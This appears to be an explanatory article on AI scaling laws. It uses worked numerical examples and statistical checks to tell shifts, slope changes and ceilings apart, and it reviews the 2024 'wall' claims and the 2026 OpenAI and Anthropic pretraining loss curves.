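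Whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers a model's ceiling can also depend on how many attempts a user can check. In many of Cheng and colleagues' tests, especially in mathematics, the training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

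To measure game performance without a built-in ceiling, Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. They compared every pair of trained networks on the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other, enough for the network with more compute to win about 80% and 78% of comparisons, respectively. The average game score was much harder to forecast than the rating.

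At a hundred times the compute used for the fit, the ratings were about 80 points below the forecast in both games. The trend may have weakened slightly, or the predicted settings may not have been the best. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for reinforcement learning in every environment.

### Straight lines and exponentially rising costs

A straight line on these charts can look better than it is. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that when a score rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, each equal gain multiplies the compute required by the same factor. If ten times the compute adds 15 percentage points, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute.

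Ord was writing mainly about inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions after training. OpenAI had published charts of this kind for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, o3 scored far higher than o1, but its high-compute version used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person could do the same task for $3. Because the chart didn't compare the models at equal cost, it was weak evidence of how much better o3 was.

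He isn't very impressed by improvements that only move a curve to the left, because they cut an exponentially rising amount of computation by a constant factor. He thinks a higher plateau or a steeper slope would be better. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect their decision. It halves the exponent of the computation needed, which doubles the slope on such a chart.

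Ord also notes that charts of this shape can come from brute force, where a model tries again and again. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why the average success rate then improves so slowly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Reaching a 90% chance of success takes 22 tries when p = 10% and about 2,300 when p = 0.1%.

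A test contains both easy and very hard problems. After the model solves the easy ones, the average failure rate depends on the very hard ones, and if there are enough of these, it falls only as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the number of nearly impossible problems in the test.

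Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gives even poorer returns than inference. Using OpenAI's charts, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the training compute. The slope for training is therefore half as steep, since the same gain takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two. Large increases were practical at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then require more compute for every answer.

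Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough compute, but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. It also says that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. ScaleRL makes this plausible, since its changes to the training recipe improved both speed and ceilings. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference.

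Other replies consider whether the results could justify higher compute costs. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a single query costing $100,000 might be worthwhile if it could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* considers a rule under which a task twice as long is worth twice as much. Under that rule, a task's value wouldn't keep up with compute costs that more than double when its length doubles, but the participant finds the rule implausible.

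These replies leave the slope of Ord's charts unchanged. Falling costs move the curve to the left, and whether that is enough depends on how fast they fall. In early 2025, Ord expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to cut costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget could increase its effective compute tenfold about every 20 months.

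## Tests that tell the cases apart

One disappointing run fits several explanations. Suppose a developer has trained models at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, in units that make the reducible loss 1 at C = 1, and all four losses lie on the law

L = 1.7 + C^(−1/6)

The next model, at C = 10⁴, should reach a loss of 1.915. It reaches 1.960.

Something in the recipe may have changed for the latest run and raised the constant by 21%. The slope may have dropped from 0.167 to 0.085 after 10³. Or there may be a ceiling at 1.960, which the old line would have hit at a compute of about 3,200. All three explanations match the five losses exactly, and they separate only at larger budgets:

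| Explanation | Loss at 10⁴ | Loss at 10⁵ | Loss at 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old law holds and the run was faulty | 1.915 if rerun | 1.847 | 1.800 |
| Shift | 1.960 | 1.877 | 1.821 |
| Smaller slope after 10³ | 1.960 | 1.914 | 1.876 |
| Ceiling | 1.960 | 1.960 | 1.960 |

It makes sense for the developer to start with the checks that need less compute. Going straight to 10⁵ would take ten times as much compute as the run where the problem appeared, and a fault in the setup would spoil the new run too.

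| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Score every model on the same unseen text and allow for the tokenizer | A change in the measurement |
| 2. Fit the floor and give its uncertainty | An unbroken law nearing its floor |
| 3. Plot local slopes of the reducible loss with error bars | Chance differences between runs |
| 4. Retune the settings at the largest scale | A faulty experiment |
| 5. Increase one input at a time | A scarce input |
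| 6. Predict a larger run, then train it | A shift, a smaller slope or a ceiling, whichever predictions fail |

### The test text and the floor

The anomaly is only 2.3% of the total loss. If the newest model's tokens were 2.3% longer on average, its loss per token could rise from 1.915 to 1.960 even though it predicted the text exactly as well as the scaling law implies. Scoring all five models on the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of bytes would reveal this.

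The floor is harder to rule out. An unbroken law with a floor of 1.93 and a slope of 0.42 fits the last three losses exactly. That law fails badly on the small runs, predicting a loss of 2.55 at C = 10, where the model reached 2.38. But a least-squares fit to all five losses gives an unbroken law with a floor of 1.80 and a slope of 0.20, which is within 0.017 of each loss. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.01 or more, the developer can't rule this law out. It predicts a loss of 1.896 at C = 10⁵, between the predictions for a shift and a smaller slope.

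In this refit, a worse result at 10⁴ raised the fitted slope from 0.167 to 0.20 because the floor also rose. The same kind of shift occurs in real fits. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 datasets that differed in deduplication, filtering and rewriting by a language model. The slope, constant and floor often moved in opposing directions, so each is hard to interpret without the other two.

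### Local slopes with error bars

A local slope is the slope between two neighbouring budgets:

local slope = log[(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E)] / log(C₂/C₁)

In the example, the slope is 0.167 for each of the first three steps and 0.085 for the last. A moderate error in the floor doesn't change the fact that the slope falls by about half. From the third step to the last, it falls from 0.147 to 0.072 with a floor of 1.65, and from 0.192 to 0.103 with a floor of 1.75.

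Noise is a bigger threat. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss between repeated runs, the standard error of a local slope is approximately

σ·√[1/(L₁ − E)² + 1/(L₂ − E)²] / ln(C₂/C₁)

With noise of σ = 0.005, the last slope is 0.085 ± 0.011, clearly below 0.167 and above zero. With σ = 0.02, it is 0.085 ± 0.043, and the range within two standard errors includes both 0.167 (no change) and zero (a ceiling). The standard error has the reducible loss in its denominator, so the same noise makes the slope less certain as models approach the floor.

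Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) report in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that changing only the random initialization can change a model's loss by up to 4%. At a loss of 1.915, that is 0.077, which is more than the whole anomaly. Many setups probably vary much less, but a developer who hasn't repeated any runs doesn't know how much theirs varies.

### Retuning, then adding one input at a time

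To retune at 10⁴, the developer trains again with higher and lower values of the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, until the best value of each lies between two worse ones. If the loss drops to 1.915, the old settings caused the higher loss. If 1.960 is still the best result, the settings tested aren't the cause. Ten such trials use as much compute as one run at 10⁵, so many teams tune small models and use a rule to extrapolate the best settings to larger ones.

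The smaller runs need to be tuned as carefully as the largest one. If only the largest model gets a careful hyperparameter search, its loss improves relative to the others, and the line can falsely look straight, or even steeper than before.

Retuning can make an apparent ceiling disappear. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, found that larger models trained on repeated text need much more weight decay. When they scaled the settings to match and pooled the predictions of several models, loss on a fixed dataset kept falling with compute, while earlier recipes got worse. Their rule for choosing the settings still gave values close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit it.

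A scarce input could also explain the 1.960. Assume that the two-variable law holds with exponents of one third for both size and data. A model 6.7 times too large for its budget, trained on 6.7 times too little text, would then have a loss of exactly 1.960 at C = 10⁴. The test is to double one input while leaving the other alone:

| Cause of the 1.960 | Twice the text | Twice the parameters |
|---|---|---|
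| Too little text, too large a model | 1.918 | 1.948 |
| Shift, with a balanced model | 1.933 | 1.933 |
| Ceiling | 1.960 | 1.960 |

Each run uses twice as much compute as the original. Doubling both inputs in one run would use four times as much and hide the imbalance between them. The same procedure works for other inputs, such as context length or the number of reinforcement learning problems.

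### How noise sets the price of an answer

Suppose the loss of 1.960 survives all these checks. The developer then writes down the predictions for a larger run before training it. Gadre and colleagues extrapolated this way successfully, predicting the result of a run that used 300 times the compute of the experiments they fitted.

The size of run required depends on the noise. A reasonable standard is that two predictions should differ by at least four standard deviations, so that even a result halfway between them would be two away from each. If the loss at 10⁴ is known exactly and the noise is the same at every scale, one new run needs this many times the compute of the run at 10⁴:

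| Standard deviation between runs | To separate a shift from the smaller slope | To separate the smaller slope from a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.010 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.015 | 340 | 22 |
| 0.020 | no budget is enough | 76 |

The floor explains the last row. A shifted line and a shallower one both approach 1.70, so the gap between them widens at first and then narrows. It peaks at 0.063, at about 3,800 times the compute. Beyond that point, a bigger run provides less evidence about the slope.

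Repeating runs is often a better use of compute than making a single run larger. With a standard deviation of 0.015 between runs, a single run would need 340 times the original compute to separate a shift from the smaller slope. Averaging four runs halves the noise, so four runs at six times the original compute are enough, or 24 times in total. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models and also found that several small models can be more informative than one large one, because results vary with the random seed.

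The run at the starting point needs repeating too. If the average loss at 10⁴ is 1.950 but the developer happened to get 1.960, using the average lowers the smaller-slope prediction for 10⁵ from 1.914 to 1.898. That shift of 0.016 is nearly half the gap the larger run was supposed to detect.

### One power law or a broken one

Can statistics choose between the explanations without a larger run? Adding constants to a formula always lets it fit at least as well, so analysts add a penalty for each constant. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

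AIC = misfit + 2k

where k is the number of constants and the misfit, when the noise is known, is the sum of the squared errors divided by σ². The lowest score wins. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n, where n is the number of data points, so it is the stricter of the two once there are eight points or more.

An unbroken law has three constants: floor, height and slope. A shift adds one, the new height, and a ceiling also adds one, its level. A sharp break adds two, its position and the new slope. The example gives these AIC scores:

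| Standard deviation between runs | Unbroken law | Shift | Ceiling | Sharp break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 24.5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.010 | 10.6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.020 | 7.2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

With little noise, the unbroken law scores much worse than the alternatives. With a lot of noise, it scores slightly better, because their extra constants don't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for them. The score doesn't separate a shift from a ceiling in either case, and the sharp break scores worse than those two only because of the penalty for its extra constant. The developer can use the comparison to detect a change, but needs another experiment to identify what changed.

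Measuring the noise separately also matters. Analysts often estimate it from the misfit, but a formula with as many constants as data points has no misfit, so it would win every comparison. The one-break formula from Caballero and colleagues has six constants, and the example has only five runs.

Another problem is that the break was placed at 10³ after the losses were known. A break at 2,000 followed by a slope of 0.05 fits equally well, as does a break anywhere from 10³ to about 3,200 with a suitable slope after it. At the upper end of that range the slope is zero, so a continuous range of fits connects the smaller slope to the ceiling.

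Searching for the best position also produces false alarms. Suppose an analyst tries nine positions, and each has a 5% chance of showing a break that isn't there. If the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 37%. Neighbouring positions rely on mostly the same runs, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. A fair test repeats the search on artificial data. The analyst generates many sets of losses from the unbroken law with realistic noise, finds the best break in each, and counts how often it improves the fit at least as much as the break in the real data does. Alternatively, the analyst can fix the position now and test it on future runs.

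*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses a simpler broken law with five constants:

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

The ordinary law is the special case e = 0. When both terms are positive, the local slope of the reducible loss is an average of c and f, weighted by the size of each term. The steeper term shrinks faster, so the slope gradually moves toward the smaller exponent. All the optimizers in the study share one floor, a, so any differences between them have to appear in the other constants. This avoids the problem in Volkova and colleagues' separate fits, which gave each optimizer its own floor for the same text.

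A sum like this bends very slowly when the exponents are close. With slopes of 0.167 and 0.085, the ratio of the two terms changes by a factor of only 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. It would take about 23 tenfold increases for the sum to go from 90% one term to 90% the other. The formula therefore can't represent the sudden break in the example, and an analyst who used it might wrongly conclude that no break had occurred.

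The main subject of that paper is ADANA, an optimizer that lengthens its memory of past gradients as training proceeds. Its advantage over AdamW appeared to grow or shrink with scale depending on one setting, which controls how strongly that memory affects each update. At 0.85, ADANA's compute multiplier over AdamW grew with scale, reaching about 1.4. At 0.75, ADANA still beat AdamW, but by less as models grew. The team searched for the best learning rate on models of up to 664 million parameters and used a fitted rule for larger ones, up to 2.6 billion. The largest model took about 17 times the compute of the largest one with a full search, so the retuning step is incomplete at the scales where the trends matter most.

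Adding breaks to a scaling law makes its forecasts more fragile. Wizwand's *Scaling-law extrapolation on TinyStories high-D holdout* (2026), a table on a website that collects benchmark results, compares how well several formulas, fitted to models trained on fewer children's stories, predict the loss of models trained on more. The error on a logarithmic scale was 0.057 for Chinchilla's law and 69.62 for a law with two breaks. An error that large means the fitted curve predicted absurd values. In Wizwand's table for the Farseer runs, the errors were closer, at 0.017 for Chinchilla's law and 0.07 for the law with two breaks.

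### A ceiling of the design or of the task

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) shows how much depends on these steps. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah trained 90 image classifiers with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, many of them small enough for microcontrollers. They used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They compared a plain convolutional network, ScaleCNN, with MobileNetV2, which is designed to need little computation, and trained each size with five random seeds.

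Error fell as the networks got wider, but by less and less. ScaleCNN's local slope against the number of parameters fell from 0.23 to 0.10. MobileNetV2's slope fell to 0.006 at the largest size, and Alnemari and colleagues call this flattening a capacity ceiling.

They plotted the share of images classified wrongly and didn't subtract a floor. These are therefore apparent slopes, which would decline even if the law were unbroken. Subtracting an assumed floor of 20% from ScaleCNN's published error rates shows how much this matters:

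| Parameters, from smaller to larger network | Slope, no floor | Slope, 20% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 to 80,000 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 80,000 to 175,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 175,000 to 307,000 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 307,000 to 680,000 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 680,000 to 1.2 million | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.2 million to 2.7 million | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 2.7 million to 4.7 million | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The steady decline disappears, so ScaleCNN's easing slope isn't evidence of a break. This doesn't prove that the law is unbroken, because nobody measured a floor of 20%.

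By contrast, MobileNetV2 still flattens with the same 20% floor. Its last three slopes are 0.25, 0.12 and 0.02. Going from 9 million to 19.8 million parameters raised accuracy from 70.01% to 70.15%, a gain about equal to its standard error. If the previous local slope of 0.04 had continued, accuracy would have risen by 0.9 points, far too much for random variation to obscure.

Yet the smaller ScaleCNN, with 4.7 million parameters, classified 75.3% of the same test images correctly after training on the same 50,000 images. Accuracy on this task can therefore reach at least five points above MobileNetV2's plateau, so the difficulty of the images didn't cause that plateau.

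Calling the plateau a ceiling of the design is more accurate but still slightly overstated. All networks of one type used the same training settings, so nobody retuned the largest. The networks also grew wider without getting deeper. The largest MobileNetV2 had 396 parameters for every training image, so it may have needed more images, even though ScaleCNN did better with the same number. The results establish a plateau for MobileNetV2 when it is widened with these settings and this dataset. A deeper version, stronger regularization or more images might raise it.

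The study also contains a kink that appeared across all five seeds. Among the smallest MobileNetV2 networks, the local slope went from 0.44 to 0.08 and back up to 0.23. Alnemari and colleagues suspect that at certain widths an internal layer gains or loses a whole channel. A bend that isn't due to chance may therefore still come from a network design that grows in uneven steps. They acknowledge that 8 sizes of one network and 10 of the other are too few to choose between a single power law, a broken power law and other smooth curves, and they recommend testing more sizes and comparing the fits with AIC or BIC.

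### What published fits leave out

Most readers can't apply these checks to someone else's scaling law, because the papers don't give enough detail. Li and colleagues examined 51 papers on scaling:

| Detail provided | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
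| Description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Individual scores or saved models | 17 |

Without individual scores, nobody else can refit the floor or calculate local slopes. Fifteen of the papers didn't explain how they counted parameters or training compute, and the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann shows how much the counting method can affect the results.

The fits also tend to use few data points and small models. Among papers that reported how many data points they used, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was usually below 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far a law can safely be extended, or on how wide a range of compute the fitted runs should cover. They propose a checklist of the choices that can change a fitted law, covering the equation,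 the training runs, how losses are collected and the fitting method.

When two papers report different slopes and neither provides its data, the difference is weak evidence that scaling itself differed. The published laws may still be correct.

Weng added a toy simulation to her June 2026 essay to demonstrate this sensitivity. Readers can adjust the precision of the losses, the noise and the range of runs in the fit, and see how small changes produce quite different curves and resource plans, according to *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技.

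The worked example is sensitive in the same way. Fitting the last three losses instead of all five raises the estimated floor from 1.80 to 1.93. Rounding also changes the slope. On the original law, the losses at 10⁵ and 10⁶ are 1.847 and 1.800, which give a slope of 0.167, but rounding them to 1.85 and 1.80 gives 0.176.

An error in a fitted scaling exponent can change the recommended model size much more than it changes the loss a developer will get. Suppose the best model size grows as C^0.50, but a developer believes it grows as C^0.46. After a millionfold increase in compute, the planned model is too small by a factor of 1.7. But the loss changes slowly around the best size. If the loss formula's exponents for model size and data are both one third, the mistake raises the reducible loss by only about 1.7%.

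### Who has to prove what

Failing to detect a gain doesn't establish that there are no further gains. Suppose the run at 10⁵ also gives a loss of 1.960, and that the standard deviation between runs is 0.005. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.007, so the true gain could be as large as 0.014. This result rejects a shift, which predicted a gain of 0.083, and the slope of 0.085, which predicted 0.046, but it can't reject a slope of 0.02.

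Anyone who claims a ceiling should therefore state the largest gain the results still allow, which in this case is a slope of about 0.024. A slope of 0.02 would disappoint the developer, but it would be a changed slope rather than a ceiling.

The claim also requires tuned runs at more than one budget beyond the suspected ceiling, enough of every input, and a loss clearly above the floor. It should name the training recipe too, because a plateau under one language-model recipe is weak evidence about the next, just as MobileNetV2's plateau was weak evidence about ScaleCNN.

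People who say that the law holds also have to state, before the run, which constants they are holding fixed and how large a miss they would accept. If they mean the original line, a loss of 1.960 at 10⁴ counts against them once retuning and extra inputs have failed to bring it down to 1.915. If they fall back on saying the line has shifted, they are predicting a loss of 1.877 at 10⁵, and a result of 1.914 counts against that prediction.

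It is reasonable to suspect the settings first, but not after someone has searched them properly. The floor is easier to keep adjusting to defend an unbroken law. If the run at 10⁵ does come out at 1.914, a defender can still get a respectable fit, within 0.02 of all six losses, by raising the floor again, from 1.80 to 1.83. But the previous version, with its floor of 1.80, predicted 1.896. With a standard deviation of 0.005, that prediction would have missed by more than three standard deviations.

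The new version also has a simple test. If any later model trained on the same kind of text, with the same context length, has an average loss clearly below 1.83 on the same unseen test text, then 1.83 can't be the floor.

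## The reported wall of 2024 and the loss curves of 2026

The best-known claim that scaling had failed dates from November 2024, when news outlets reported that AI companies had hit a "wall". OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss curves two years later. Neither the news reports nor the curves show how loss changes with compute, so they can't directly test a scaling law that relates the two.

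### What people claimed in 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it wasn't reliably better at tasks such as coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported much the same about Orion and added that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini had also fallen short of expectations. Both stories relied on unnamed sources and described how well the models did on tasks, but neither included a loss figure.

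That same week, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company earlier in the year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Taken literally, that statement describes a ceiling. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he predicted the end of pretraining "as we know it" for a different reason. He said compute was still growing, but there was only one internet. The two-variable law itself predicts that loss will flatten under such a shortage of text.

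The denials contained no data either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling would probably continue, but admitted he was extrapolating from the past and had no theory to guarantee it.

Many of the news stories mentioned scaling laws without making clear what had gone wrong. Orion's loss might have missed its predicted value, or it might have matched the prediction while the model was less useful than people had hoped. An engineer could have told a reporter that the model was a disappointment in either case. Ord's distinction between the law and its practical value implies that only a missed prediction would count against the law.

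### GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it its largest model so far. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed it from its API that July.

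GPT-4.5 did better than the smaller GPT-4o, so its scores don't support a ceiling, although many commentators took the model as confirmation of the wall. The scores suggest that OpenAI could get more for its money from reinforcement learning, which may be why GPT-4.5 seemed disappointing.

Google made the opposite claim when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote that the pretraining gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight". Google published no loss curve to support this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI lists the previous best model at 150. But Vinyals also credited better post-training, and the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

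### OpenAI's thirteen losses

Much better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 base models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. A base model has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki hoped to persuade AI developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they wouldn't cross until they could monitor their models better.

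Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, except for GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives some of the values: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

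Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Letting the data choose the date of a break leads analysts to find breaks too often, but the drop in 2026 is several times larger than any earlier movement among the models from GPT-4 onwards.

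The long flat stretch partly bears out the 2024 reports. On this measure, OpenAI's pretraining really had made little progress.

GPT-4.5 may even have missed its scaling law. The law relates a fall in loss to an increase in compute, but the answer depends on the floor, which Pachocki lists as unknown. The table assumes a slope of 1/6 and shows how many times more compute the old recipe would need for each improvement:

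| Assumed floor | From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 1.8 | 45 |
| 0.70 | 2.4 | 1,400 |

When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. If GPT-4's loss was close to GPT-4o's, as the flat curve suggests, the tenfold increase produced only the improvement expected from 1.3 to 2.4 times as much compute. A poorly tuned run, a shortage of text or a shallower slope on code could explain the shortfall. Karpathy's estimate could also be wrong.

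The chart may also understate the improvement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5's tokens hold more text than GPT-4's, its loss per token is higher for the same quality of prediction. Tokens 6% longer would account for the whole shortfall if the floor is 0.70, but they would have to be 16% longer if it is 0.50. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the loss per byte and the compute for both models.

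### A stall followed by catch-up

The least dramatic explanation for the 2026 kink is that OpenAI's pretraining stalled and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the kink, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI then had two years of improvements to apply and much unused computing capacity. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, enough time for one very large run or several overlapping ones.

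Earlier reporting fits this account. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had fixed problems in its pretraining while developing a model code-named Garlic. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, reportedly told colleagues that the company had used a much smaller model to improve on GPT-4.5, its best pretrained model until then.

A stall can bend a chart of loss over time even while the scaling law holds exactly. In an invented example, two developers start with a loss of 0.90, a floor of 0.50 and a slope of 1/6, and the compute available to each triples every year. One uses all of it as it arrives. The other keeps releasing models built on its old pretraining for two years, then catches up in six months.

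| Months since the start | Loss, steady developer | Loss, stalled developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 12 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 24 | 0.777 | 0.900 |
| 30 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

In the last six months, the stalled developer's loss falls six times as fast as the steady developer's. Someone who only plotted loss against date would see a wall and then a breakthrough, but the reducible losses of both developers lie on the same straight line when plotted against compute.

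The size of OpenAI's improvement is also compatible with catch-up. Suppose its training compute and the efficiency of its recipes could each have tripled every year, close to the estimates from Ord and Epoch AI quoted earlier. Over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, that would give a combined gain of about 240 times. At a slope of 1/6, this is enough to explain the whole fall in loss unless the floor is above roughly 0.66. The improvement therefore doesn't require an unusual speed-up in research, although these figures can't rule one out.

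### More compute, better recipes or faster research

Catch-up describes when the improvement came but not what caused it. If OpenAI trained on more compute with its old recipe, its models moved along the existing line. If it applied two years of better recipes, the line shifted down. gw's account includes both, and the published losses don't show how much each contributed.

Improvements to recipes can be large. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, six years of better data and model recipes together had about the same effect as using 44 times the compute. But those experiments end with the public methods of 2025, so they don't directly show what OpenAI did in 2026.

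A more consequential explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do some of it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating and will keep accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

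Catch-up and a permanent speed-up in research would lead to different losses in 2027. If the steep fall came from catch-up, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, because the backlog will run out. If research has permanently sped up, the steep fall should continue for longer.

The reason for the kink matters a lot for the timing of Pachocki's own forecast. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss is between about 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would enter that range in about two and a half months at METR's newer rate, or about a year and a half at the older rate. Both estimates assume that the loss falls in a straight line over time, which no scaling law justifies.

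### Could the measurement be at fault?

Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

The small sample is less of a problem here than in many studies because OpenAI scored every model on the same code. An unusually difficult sample would raise every model's loss and leave the differences between models mostly intact. A bigger limitation is that the sample comes from a single codebase and may not represent other text.

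The tokenizer could plausibly explain some of the flatness between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it's a poor explanation for the fall in 2026. To lower the loss per token from 0.904 to 0.761 without improving prediction, OpenAI would have had to switch to tokens that hold about 16% less text.

The mix of training data could matter more. A developer that puts more code into pretraining should get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves less on novels or news. Raschka, who takes the chart as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing, gives adjusting the amount of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains. Recent models could also have an advantage on recent code because they have seen more of the programming tools and habits it reflects. In both cases, the models would be better at predicting OpenAI's code, but the size of the improvement would be a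 poor guide to the loss on everything else.

Training details can also change the loss. Kaplan lists several in his reply to Pachocki, including how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch in format between the test text and the training text. These can make the loss look worse without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there.

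Measuring the same 13 models' loss per byte on a second body of text would test most of these suspicions. If the kink appeared there too, neither the tokenizer nor the choice of code as the test text could explain it.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in Kaplan's reply. He agrees with Pachocki that developers need shared measures for slowing down, but he doesn't want them to rely on loss alone. His main evidence is a set of models with nearly the same loss and very different abilities. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 机器之心 lists them with the losses:

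| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan attributes most such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which happens after the pretraining loss is measured.

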